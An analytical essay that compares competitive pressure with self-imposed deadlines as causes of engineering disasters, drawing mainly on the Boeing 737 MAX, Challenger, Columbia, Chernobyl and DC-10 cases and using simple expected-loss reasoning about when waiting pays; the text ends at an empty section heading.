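# Rival competitors and internal deadlines as sources of pressure in engineering disasters

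## Two kinds of pressure and how to tell them apart

Investigators of engineering disasters often conclude that the people involved were in a hurry. In some cases, a company feared that a rival would take its customers if it paused. In others, the organisation, or the government above it, had set a deadline that it could have changed. One might expect competition to be harder to resist, because whoever sets a deadline can move it, while no single company can end the competition. Whether this is true matters to any organisation deciding whether to wait or go ahead, including the companies that now train the most capable AI models. The comparison relies mainly on five cases.

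- Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for a committee of the US House of Representatives blamed, among other things, production pressure arising from competition with the A320neo, a new aircraft from the European manufacturer Airbus, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) (the FAA is the US aviation regulator).
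- The US space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA, the US space agency, had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990, as the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recorded.
- The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. NASA had no competitor to beat, but its managers were working towards a space station launch on 19 February 2004, a date that staff described to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) as a source of pressure.
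- Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running after a power loss. The test took advantage of a planned maintenance shutdown, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*, and no competitor stood to gain from a postponement.
- In 2020 several drug companies raced to bring out vaccines against Covid-19. They nonetheless agreed to wait for safety data before seeking approval, which makes theirs the one race of the five in which the competitors held back.

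### Definitions

Schedule pressure is any force that makes people act sooner than they think is safe. A demanding timetable does not count if the people working to it honestly think the job is safe. The Columbia board remarked that aggressive schedules are often the sign of a healthy institution, but it worried that safety and schedule sometimes compete, so managers have to watch how the schedule affects people's decisions.

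Rival pressure is schedule pressure that exists because a competitor will gain if the organisation waits. An internal deadline is a date or output target that the organisation, or an authority above it, has set and could change. A date that NASA keeps to satisfy the White House and Congress is therefore internal, because those bodies could accept a later one. A target of twenty-four flights a year is also internal, and amounts to a deadline roughly every fifteen days.

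The two kinds of pressure differ in what would relieve them. If the hurry would end without the competitor, it is rival pressure. If the competitor remained but the chief executive granted everyone six more months, the pressure from a purely internal deadline would end, but a company under rival pressure would still lose the customers who will not wait.

Most organisations feel both kinds of pressure, because managers turn competition into deadlines and engineers rarely deal with the competitor directly. At Boeing, senior managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to Rick Larsen, the congressman who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max*. NASA had no apparent rival, but its headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February 2004. An engineer looking at either clock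 would have had much the same experience, so asking staff whether they felt rushed cannot show which kind of pressure they were under. One has to ask where the date came from and what would have happened if it had slipped.

### Five questions for each case

1. Who set the pace? The people under a deadline may not know. Many NASA employees attributed the February 2004 date to Sean O'Keefe, the agency's new Administrator. The board traced it to a planning exercise in 2001, when managers rearranged the station's assembly to fit a limit of four shuttle flights a year, and elsewhere called the resulting date an "artificial requirement".

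2. Who had the power to move the date? This means an identifiable person or body able to grant more time. Having such a person is no guarantee that anyone will ask. Shuttle and station managers at first assumed that they would get an extension if circumstances warranted one, yet by the end of 2002, the board found, nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to stand up and admit that the date was out of reach. In a race the chief executive can still move the company's own date, though not the competitor's.

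3. What would waiting have cost, and whom? The cost of waiting is whatever the decision-maker loses by delaying: money, market share, standing or a career. A delay that costs a company very little may cost the manager who orders it a great deal.

4. Was that loss recoverable? In May 1986 NASA planned to launch two spacecraft towards Jupiter, and the Challenger commission noted that missing the launch period meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. Nobody could move that date, so the pressure was substantial, but the same opportunity would have come round again. A customer who signs a long contract with a competitor may not come round again for a decade.

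5. Did the pressure act early, on the design, or late, on the decision to go ahead? Late pressure falls on a meeting, with named people who can still refuse. Early pressure falls on many small choices about parts, tests and training, few of which look like a decision to take a risk, and by the time anyone asks whether to proceed the hazard is part of the machine. Changes of plan also become dearer with time. In the planning of shuttle cargoes, the Challenger commission found, a change more than about eight months before launch cost very little, while one at five months could raise the resources needed by some 30 percent.

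### When waiting pays

The comparison also needs a standard for saying that someone should have waited, and a simple one will do. Let *p* be the probability of an accident if the organisation goes ahead now, *q* the lower probability if it waits, *L* the loss from an accident and *C* the cost of waiting. Waiting pays when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

that is, when the reduction in accident probability, multiplied by the loss from an accident, exceeds the cost of waiting.

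The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, thought that shuttles flying under loosened safety criteria had about a one percent chance of failure. If a repair would cut this to 0.1 percent, and losing the vehicle and crew counts as a $5 billion loss, then waiting for the repair lowers the expected loss by 0.009 × $5 billion, or $45 million. The $5 billion is an invented figure, and it puts a price on lives, which many people will not accept. For a single flight, the $45 million gain justifies a delay costing $20 million but not one costing $100 million. If the repair also protects the next nineteen flights, the gain grows to about $900 million, which justifies the $100 million delay too. Someone who considers only the next launch will therefore delay too rarely.

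The answer depends heavily on the estimate of *p*. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated for NASA that failures of the shuttle's heat-protection tiles would destroy an orbiter on about one mission in 1,000, and that debris accounted for about 40 percent of that risk. With the same hypothetical loss of $5 billion, stopping all debris damage to the tiles would be worth only $2 million a flight. A manager who trusted that figure and considered only the next flight could have applied the rule correctly and still refused almost any delay. The study dealt with tiles, however, and the foam that doomed Columbia broke the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material.

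Waiting also has to change *p*. One cause of the explosion at Chernobyl was a flaw in the control rods. In certain conditions, inserting them to stop the reaction could briefly speed it up in part of the core. Engineers at another Soviet plant had identified this effect in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised a correction but never made one, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. As a result, *p* did not change in the three years before the explosion.

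Whether a risk seems worth taking also depends on whose losses are counted. A manager who postpones a launch is certain to lose standing immediately. If the manager instead approves a launch with a one percent chance of disaster, there will be no disaster 99 times in 100, and in the remaining case the manager will share the blame with everyone else who signed. NASA staff told the Columbia board that they won praise for every extra day they found in the schedule. The organisation loses far more from an accident than any one manager does, and passengers or neighbours may lose their lives without having had any say. Going ahead can therefore be the better choice for a manager but not for the organisation, or for the organisation but not for the public. Either conflict can arise under pressure from a rival or a deadline.

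The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of Challenger. It means coming to accept a known fault as normal because earlier uses ended well despite it. Each safe use makes the fault seem less dangerous, although it has not changed.

In terms of the rule, normalisation lowers people's estimate of *p* until waiting appears to gain nothing. Before a shuttle flight in late 2002, NASA's safety office put the chance of foam staying attached at a key spot at 99 percent; the Columbia board, counting properly, found that foam had come off there on about one flight in ten. This complicates the definition of schedule pressure, because someone who no longer sees the risk is not acting against their own view of it and may sincerely say they felt no pressure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan held that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct by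 managers who knew the danger and gave in to the timetable. But normalisation and schedule pressure can reinforce each other. Feynman argued that when engineering cannot keep up with a launch schedule, people alter the safety criteria, often with apparently logical arguments, so that they can still certify the flights in time. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* also lists production pressure among the elements of Vaughan's concept.

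### What a set of disasters cannot show

Four of the five cases are here because they ended in catastrophe. This is a serious limitation, since an organisation that feels the pressure and waits has no accident and usually no inquiry. In the summer of 2002, for example, with the February 2004 date already fixed, NASA grounded the entire shuttle fleet over technical problems found during routine maintenance. The Columbia board thought that NASA had handled these problems well. A few months later, under the same deadline, NASA flew with a known foam problem, and people wrote up the earlier delay only because of the accident that followed.

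Studying only projects that ended in accidents makes it especially hard to compare the two kinds of pressure. If competitors figured in half of all accident inquiries, that might mean that pressure from rivals is hard to resist, or only that most companies that build dangerous machines have competitors. To tell which, we would need to know how many organisations waited despite a rival and how many waited despite an internal deadline, but accident reports contain neither number.

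The other weakness is hindsight. Investigators work backwards from the wreck, and since nearly every large project has a schedule, they can nearly always find one to blame. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, as saying that every manager denied any schedule pressure while the workers, "to a person", reported a lot of it. The board sided with the workers but was much more careful about the consequences, writing that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. It is far easier to establish that pressure existed than that it changed a decision, and readers of accident reports tend to treat the two as the same.

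The other inquiries have similar weaknesses. Staff working for the Democratic majority on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objected that the report's leading finding, on competition with Airbus, rested partly on a newspaper article. The advisers who reported on Chernobyl in 1986 accepted a Soviet account that blamed the accident on operators breaking rules. In 1992 they withdrew several of those accusations, gave far more weight to the reactor's design and warned that their view might change again. The two shuttle inquiries are not wholly independent of each other. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, Vaughan, whose ideas came from studying Challenger, largely wrote the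 chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents.

Both weaknesses can be reduced but not removed. The vaccine race is an example of competitors waiting, which a list of accidents could not include. Studies of many organisations can compare years with accidents to years without them, and a worked model of two competing firms starts from what each stands to gain rather than from a known outcome. Documents written before the accident are the best protection against hindsight. In December 2002, a month before Columbia's last launch, shuttle and station managers showed the NASA Administrator a chart that put the most probable date for the station launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004 but kept the target at 19 February.

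## Boeing 737 MAX: a race with Airbus

Few accidents have left as many documents from before the event as the two 737 MAX crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, including emails that Boeing employees wrote years before the first crash. Together with the public record of orders and deliveries, these documents show fairly precisely where competition with Airbus affected Boeing's decisions and where it did not.

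### How Airbus changed Boeing's plans

Boeing and Airbus supply most of the world's large airliners, and their best-selling models are single-aisle jets, the Boeing 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, and the Airbus A320. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the A320 with new engines that promised to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new replacement for the 737 since 2005. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of its airliner division, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing should probably build a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade instead.

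That spring Gerard Arpey, the chief executive of American Airlines, called Jim McNerney, his counterpart at Boeing. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. Arpey told McNerney that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus, and that Boeing would have to offer something comparable soon to keep the business. On 20 July American announced an order for 260 aircraft of the A320 family, 130 of them neos. It also promised to buy 100 737s of the existing model and 100 with new engines, although Boeing had not yet given final approval to the re-engined version. Boeing launched the 737 MAX on 30 August, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

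Boeing dropped its plan for a new aircraft within about seven months of Albaugh's speech, and the immediate reason was a competitor's sale. Re-engining the 737 was also cheaper. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated in 2011 that it would cost about $3 billion, compared with around $10 billion for a new design. McNerney and his board could have kept to the original plan, but Airbus would then have been alone in offering a fuel-saving single-aisle jet for several years. This was rival pressure in the strict sense, because airlines commonly keep an aircraft for two decades or more, and Boeing would have struggled to win back many of the customers it lost in that time.

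Competition from Airbus pushed Boeing towards a particular kind of aircraft, an old design with new engines. That choice is not reckless in itself, and Airbus had just done the same with the A320.

### From the engines to MCAS

The 737 sits closer to the ground than the A320, so larger engines would not fit in the old position under the wing. Boeing's engineers mounted them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew with its nose high, the engine casings produced lift ahead of the centre of gravity, which tended to push the nose higher still. In some conditions the pilot's controls would have become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall (the point where the wing stops producing enough lift), which certification rules do not allow. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small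 wing at the tail, to push the nose down whenever a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

Both crashes happened this way. The day before the Lion Air accident, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor whose reading was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. It activated four times on the six-minute Ethiopian Airlines flight.

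### The promise of no simulator training

Pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft must learn the differences, and the FAA sets the level of training they need. Level B training can take place on a computer, but higher levels can require a flight simulator, which costs airlines money and takes pilots off duty. Boeing's managers decided early on that 737 pilots should be able to move to the MAX with Level B training or less. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that this was a "design objective".

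In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the old model and the new one, and to reimburse direct training costs beyond ten hours. Southwest ordered 150 of the aircraft that month, so the penalty could have reached $150 million. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, later estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the penalty would have been an unwelcome but manageable loss, equal to the profit on ten to thirteen aircraft.

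When a proposed cockpit alert threatened the training goal in March 2014, one employee reminded colleagues that Boeing had told all its customers to expect no training requirement above Level B, and warned of "very severe consequences" for the programme. That July, Boeing announced in a press release that existing 737 pilots would need no simulator course. The FAA did not make its provisional decision on training until August 2016.

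The goal of keeping pilot training at Level B affected what went into the aircraft. Boeing's 787 already had synthetic airspeed, a backup that estimates an aircraft's speed from satellite positioning, wind and other data when the ordinary instruments fail. In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot told a colleague that making it standard on the MAX would probably put Level B training at risk. An internal engineering paper in March 2014 recommended it for the 737 as one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft. According to an engineer's internal complaint, reported by the *Seattle Times* and the *New York Times*, staff raised the idea with managers three times, and managers refused because of cost and training. The same engineer later told a Senate committee that his manager had said, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The quotation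 is one person's recollection of a 2015 conversation, but the emails independently confirm the worry about training.

The synthetic airspeed episode is better evidence of how Boeing ranked its priorities than of what caused the deaths. Synthetic airspeed relies partly on the angle-of-attack sensors, so it can also reveal a faulty one, and the House committee's staff thought it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue. But the Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed their problem without it and still crashed.

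In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing was not legally required to report the result to the FAA and did not do so. It continued to assume that pilots could handle such an activation. Simulator training could have prepared them, but Boeing had spent years promising that they would not need it. In January 2020, after both crashes, the company recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

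### Clocks and the Renton factory

In 2012, countdown clocks went up in the programme's main conference room. They showed the time left until the aircraft's electrical power was first switched on and until its first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, told the committee's staff that he had wanted the clocks as "an excitement generator", though he also spoke of a schedule that the team had to meet and of "the value of a day". Teal remembered them as a way to keep everyone on schedule. When the MAX first flew, in January 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options.

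After the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, the pressure moved to the assembly plant at Renton, near Seattle. Boeing raised 737 output from 42 a month to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and planned 57 for 2019. Suppliers could not keep up, and workers had to finish aircraft out of sequence. On 9 June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the plant and a retired naval officer, emailed Scott Campbell, the 737 programme's general manager. He wrote that 38 unfinished aircraft were parked outside, that the workforce was exhausted and that employees were bypassing established procedures. He recommended stopping the line until the teams had caught up.

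Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and the schedule second. The two met five weeks later. Pierson told him that the military would stop an operation with such warning signs, and Campbell, by Pierson's account, answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson retired early in August. By the first week of September the *Seattle Times* was reporting about 31,000 jobs behind schedule at Renton. Some teams had asked about a pause, and managers had told them that the effect on suppliers, airlines and Boeing's share price ruled it out.

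The connection between these conditions and the crashes is weak. Pierson wondered about a link because Boeing built both aircraft in the months after his warning, but the faulty Lion Air sensor came from a repair shop in Florida. Ethiopian investigators later blamed the second sensor failure on an electrical fault dating from production, while American and French investigators thought that something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. MCAS would have been dangerous even in a perfectly assembled aircraft. The events at Renton do show how Boeing treated a request to wait from someone who had standing and evidence and worked in the same building as the person who could grant it.

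### What came from Airbus and what came from Boeing

One way to separate competitive pressure from the pressure of internal deadlines is to ask which pressures would have eased if Airbus had left the market in 2012.

Competition from Airbus led Boeing to re-engine the 737, or at least determined when it did so. It also loosely set the delivery date, because every year of delay would have given the A320neo more of the market. The production rate did not depend on Airbus in the same way. By October 2018 Boeing had orders for nearly 4,700 MAXs, more than seven years of work at 52 a month. A pause of a few weeks would have annoyed airlines, postponed revenue and perhaps led to penalties, but the customers had already signed contracts. The managers who refused to stop the line cited suppliers, airlines and the share price, but not a rival. The targets of 52 and 57 a month were internal deadlines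 that Boeing's executives had announced to investors and could have revised.

Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing wanted to keep MAX training short, but not why it guaranteed short training, which only the FAA could approve, and then treated the guarantee as a limit on the design. Airlines that already flew A320s could take the neo with very little retraining, and Boeing wanted to offer its own customers the same convenience. But a 737 airline that switched to Airbus would have had to retrain its pilots on a different aircraft, so even with a day in a simulator, the MAX would have remained the easier choice for Southwest, which flew only 737s.

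MCAS's reliance on one sensor is the design choice least attributable to competition with Airbus. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and a Boeing engineer had raised concerns about using only one in December 2015, seventeen months before the first delivery. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to prevent MCAS from activating repeatedly. The MAX then returned to service, still a re-engined 737 competing with the A320neo. Boeing could therefore have made MCAS safer from the start and still competed with Airbus.

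Competition may partly explain Boeing's cost targets, since Airbus held prices down, and Boeing was also losing heavily on the 787 in those years. But Boeing still had cash for other purposes. William Lazonick, an economist at the University of Massachusetts whom the committee cites, calculated that from 2013 to 2019 Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends. The buybacks alone came to more than four times the estimated cost of the new aircraft that Boeing had decided not to build.

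### Was the programme rushed?

The majority staff's report took its account of Arpey's telephone call from the *New York Times*, so AirlineRatings' objection to that account has some merit. This matters less, though, because the order, the launch and Albaugh's change of mind are all on the public record and would look much the same if the call had never happened. The evidence on training and synthetic airspeed is stronger still, because most of it is Boeing's own emails and interviews with the people who ran the programme.

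The MAX's development time gives little support to the claim that competition rushed it. Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011 and delivered the first one in May 2017, five years and eight months later. Airbus took about five years and one month to bring the A320neo from launch to its first delivery in January 2016. Boeing's previous 737, which had a new wing as well as new engines, took roughly four years in the 1990s. Boeing launched the MAX nine months after Airbus launched the A320neo but delivered it sixteen months after its rival, so Boeing fell further behind during development.

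| Aircraft | Launch | First delivery | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 Next Generation | November 1993 | December 1997 | about 4 years 1 month |
| A320neo | December 2010 | January 2016 | about 5 years 1 month |
| 737 MAX | August 2011 | May 2017 | about 5 years 8 months |

The critics are right that the programme as a whole was not unusually fast, but some teams still said they were short of time. In April 2018 an employee working on the MAX flight simulators complained that the schedule "simply did not permit" corrections, and the following month another thought that Boeing's managers were pressing on when a delay would have cost them less. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf in certification, and 39 percent of those who responded believed that they had experienced undue influence.

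The evidence supports a narrower claim than the committee's. Competition determined what kind of aircraft Boeing built and roughly when it had to be ready. Boeing then had somewhat more time than Airbus, and the most important safety compromises came from protecting a cost target and a sales promise. Extra time would not have led Boeing to add a second sensor if managers still feared that a more elaborate MCAS would attract the FAA's attention and lead to more pilot training.

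### Between the crashes

The clearest case of a choice between waiting and going ahead came in the months after the Lion Air crash, because the hazard had already killed 189 people. Boeing and the FAA quickly understood the likely mechanism. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on what to do if a faulty sensor pushed the nose down, and the FAA issued an emergency directive with a similar warning the next day. Neither document named MCAS, which Boeing told airlines about a few days later.

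In early December FAA engineers estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody corrected the software, assuming that roughly one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly. The committee made the estimate public a year later. The FAA considered the risk serious enough to require a permanent repair but not to ground the MAX, which kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

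Other evidence from these months suggests that officials at Boeing and the FAA had come to believe the problem was under control. In January the FAA office that oversaw Boeing began reviewing how it had certified MCAS. A draft dated 8 February found no breach of the rules and nothing that required corrective action. On 30 January a Boeing official wrote to the FAA arguing that the lowest level of training, Level A, would be enough for MCAS. On 14 February Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the two congressmen who would later lead the House investigation that the Lion Air crash was a "one off", and blamed poor piloting. The review was still unfinished when an FAA employee printed it on 11 March, the day after the Ethiopian crash.

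The FAA could ground the fleet by emergency order, and did so on 13 March 2019, after regulators in China, the European Union and Canada had acted. Any airline could have parked its own aircraft, and Boeing could have asked them all to. No regulator needed Airbus's agreement to ground the aircraft, and the FAA had no sales to lose.

At 52 aircraft a month and Moody's estimate of the profit on each, the MAX was earning Boeing between $624 million and $780 million a month. Halting deliveries for the 132 days between the crashes would have held up about $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Boeing would also have lost some orders, and its reputation would have suffered considerably. But most of the profit would have arrived later, because Airbus had also sold years of production in advance, and an airline that cancelled a MAX would have faced another long wait.

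Whether grounding was worth that depends on the probability of a second crash. If the nearly 4,700 aircraft on order each flew for thirty years, fifteen crashes would mean one for every 9,400 aircraft-years. Boeing had delivered 387 MAXs by March 2019, and even if all of them had been flying throughout those 132 days, they would have logged only about 140 aircraft-years, which gives a 1.5 percent chance of a crash. If a crash cost $19 billion, roughly what the crashes and the grounding had cost Boeing by January 2020, then by the rule from the previous section, grounding the fleet would have reduced Boeing's expected loss by 0.015 × $19 billion, or about $285 million. That is less than half a month's profit from the aircraft, so someone who trusted the FAA's figure and counted only Boeing's money would have kept the MAX flying.

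The crash that had just happened suggested a much higher risk than the FAA had estimated. The MAX had been in service for seventeen months, and even if all 387 aircraft had been flying from the first day, the fleet would have logged fewer than 550 aircraft-years. One crash in 550 aircraft-years implies about a 25 percent chance of another in the next 140 aircraft-years. At that rate, the expected saving from grounding rises to about $4.8 billion, more than the entire postponed profit. Neither this calculation nor the one using the FAA's figure puts a value on the passengers' lives. A rate based on a single accident is very uncertain, and pilots had by then been at least partly warned. But the FAA's figure also rested on a guess about how many crews would fail, and Boeing had held a test result since 2012 that cast doubt on that guess.

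Competition with Airbus probably does not explain why the aircraft was not grounded. It gave Boeing somewhat more reason to keep the aircraft flying, but underestimating the danger was enough to make a grounding seem pointless, and the FAA, which had no competitor, underestimated it too.

### Limits on output since 2024

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the investigation exposed widespread quality-control failures, and the FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 a month. The agency had never capped a manufacturer's output before, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the cap as intended to make the company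 put safety and quality before speed.

For more than a year the FAA's cap on 737 MAX production hardly constrained Boeing, because repairs to the company's working methods and a strike in late 2024 kept output below it. The cap's greater effect was that Boeing needed FAA approval to raise production. Before 2024 Boeing's executives chose a rate and told investors about it. Afterwards FAA inspectors examined the production lines before an increase, ending with what Boeing calls a capstone review. In October 2025 the FAA allowed 42 aircraft a month, and in May 2026 Boeing completed the review for 47. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive since August 2024, has said he will raise the rate in steps of five, about six months apart.

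Accounts differ on whether a formal production cap still exists. AviationPros reported that the FAA lifted it in October 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* described output as still capped at 42 in May 2026. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before moving to 47.

Boeing had earlier spoken of reaching 52 aircraft a month by the end of 2026, but the target is now 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. In May Ortberg already expected that step to be "more of a strain" than the last one, according to CAPA's *Boeing testing production rate of 47 aircraft per month* (2026). Slow wing production then delayed a steady rate of 47, as Airways Magazine reported in *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. A new assembly line at Everett, north of Seattle, has cleared one regulatory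 step, but the FAA must still complete an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production, as Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in November in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

In May 2026, Ortberg told investors that Boeing cannot build 57 aircraft a month at Renton "with our current safety and quality processes". Boeing had planned that rate for the same factory in 2019, though the processes he meant are the stricter ones that followed the 2024 accident.

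The cap also offers a rough test of what happens when one competitor has to wait, because the FAA restricted Boeing and not Airbus. The Spokesman-Review describes faster production as crucial to Boeing's finances and to its challenge to Airbus, which now dominates the single-aisle market. Chinese airlines have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022, though trade politics had much to do with that. Yet in April 2026 Boeing had more than 6,200 airliners on order, and a new customer for a MAX would have to wait until the 2030s. "Demand is not our issue", Stephanie Pope, who now runs the airliner division, said in July, according to Khaleej Times. Boeing lost cash and some market share by holding back, but it kept thousands of orders. Slowing the Renton line in 2018 would probably have had roughly the same effect. Whether the cap has made the aircraft safer is harder to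 judge, since serious accidents are so rare that two years without one don't prove much.

### The DC-10 and the L-1011

An earlier race between two manufacturers offers a rough check on how much a rival determines a company's decisions. In the late 1960s American Airlines wanted a wide-body jet smaller than Boeing's 747. McDonnell Douglas offered the DC-10 and Lockheed the L-1011 TriStar, three-engined aircraft so alike that airlines chose between them largely on price, engines and delivery date. There was not enough demand for both. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971. The L-1011 followed in April 1972, delayed by the bankruptcy of its engine maker, Rolls-Royce.

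Many aircraft doors are larger than their frames, so the pressure inside the aircraft holds them shut like a plug. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, which left more room for cargo but meant that latches had to resist the pressure. A baggage handler who forced the outside handle could close the door with the latches only partly engaged, and the cockpit warning light would still go out. If the door then burst open at altitude, air would rush out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin would push the floor down into it. The cables that worked the tail controls ran through that floor.

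A DC-10 door burst during a ground test in 1970, and on 12 June 1972 another burst in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed, but the crew kept enough control to land, and nobody died. The US National Transportation Safety Board recommended a better lock and vents in the floor to equalise the pressure. The FAA could have made changes compulsory, but its administrator, John Shaffer, agreed with Jackson McGowen, the head of McDonnell Douglas's airliner division, that the company would instead send airlines service bulletins, which were not legally binding. The changes included a small window through which ground staff could check the position of a locking pin, but not the floor vents.

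Within weeks of the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage, wrote a memo to his managers. He thought it inevitable that the cargo doors would come open again within twenty years, and expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers did not pass on the warning, partly because they feared Convair would have to pay for the changes. On 3 March 1974, a cargo door burst on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined. The manufacturer's records wrongly showed that workers had added a plate to that aircraft to stop anyone forcing the door handle.

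The parallel with the MAX is close in one respect, because in both cases a first accident revealed the fault, the manufacturer and the FAA settled for a remedy that relied on people noticing a problem, and a second accident followed. A compulsory order in 1972 would have been awkward for McDonnell Douglas because a near-identical rival had entered service two months earlier. It is reasonable to suspect that this influenced the company, but less clear why it should have influenced the FAA.

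Lockheed was in the same race, with a later start and less money, and it designed its own cargo doors for the L-1011. No L-1011 crashed because a cargo door failed. This is modest evidence, because Lockheed built only 250 of the aircraft and may have been partly lucky. The rest of the design could also have been improved, since the FAA's later rules on strengthening and venting cabin floors covered wide-body jets in general. But the L-1011 at least shows that competing for the same customers did not force manufacturers to use the DC-10's door design.

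Lockheed did worse commercially, losing around $2.5 billion on the L-1011. It stopped building the plane in the early 1980s and never made another airliner. McDonnell Douglas sold 446 DC-10s, including a tanker version for the US Air Force, and stayed in the business until it merged with Boeing in 1997. The eight-month gap at the start doesn't explain all of that, because Lockheed was also slow to offer a long-range version and depended on a single engine supplier. But airlines never visibly rewarded Lockheed much for its better door.

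## Challenger: political targets and commercial competition together

Boeing's customers could buy from Airbus, but NASA's competitive position in 1986 was less clear-cut. Although NASA was a government agency and no other American organisation flew astronauts, it also sold room in the shuttle's cargo bay to satellite owners, who could use Ariane, an uncrewed European rocket, instead. NASA had promised frequent, cheap flights both to the government, which paid for the shuttle, and to the companies that hired it.

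Four pressures might have affected the decision to launch Challenger on 28 January 1986. NASA had a target for the number of flights, Ariane was competing for its customers, two planetary missions had to launch in May, and Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rocket motors, was negotiating its next contract. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol advised NASA to wait for warmer weather and then withdrew the advice.

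### The flight-rate target

From the beginning NASA had advertised the shuttle as a way to make space operations "routine and economical", according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). The shuttle had to fly often to be economical, because much of the cost was fixed. One early plan assumed a flight every week. On 4 July 1982, the day the shuttle finished its test flights, President Reagan announced that it would be the main launch vehicle for military and civilian government missions, and that the programme's first priority was to make it fully operational and cost-effective. By 1985 NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990.

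NASA flew nine missions in 1985 and planned 15 for 1986, which the Rogers Commission doubted it could have managed. Its two flight simulators could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had received only about 65 percent of its planned stock of spare parts, so technicians took parts from one orbiter to fit in another. Of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed before its last flight, 45 came from other orbiters. Many contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida were working 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue and shift work contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle was due to lift off.

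The target was an internal deadline, and the commission found no sign that anyone had based it on the staff and equipment available. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center, told its investigators that his colleagues had complained about late cargo changes, but that the political advantages of the changes outweighed their objections.

The flight rate can be connected to the booster problem through the timing of one inspection. NASA held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters on 19 January and found that hot gas had eroded a joint seal of the same kind that would fail on Challenger. With a slower schedule, NASA would have had this finding before the review. It might not have made much difference, though, since NASA had seen such erosion on earlier flights and had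 kept flying.

### Ariane and the price of a flight

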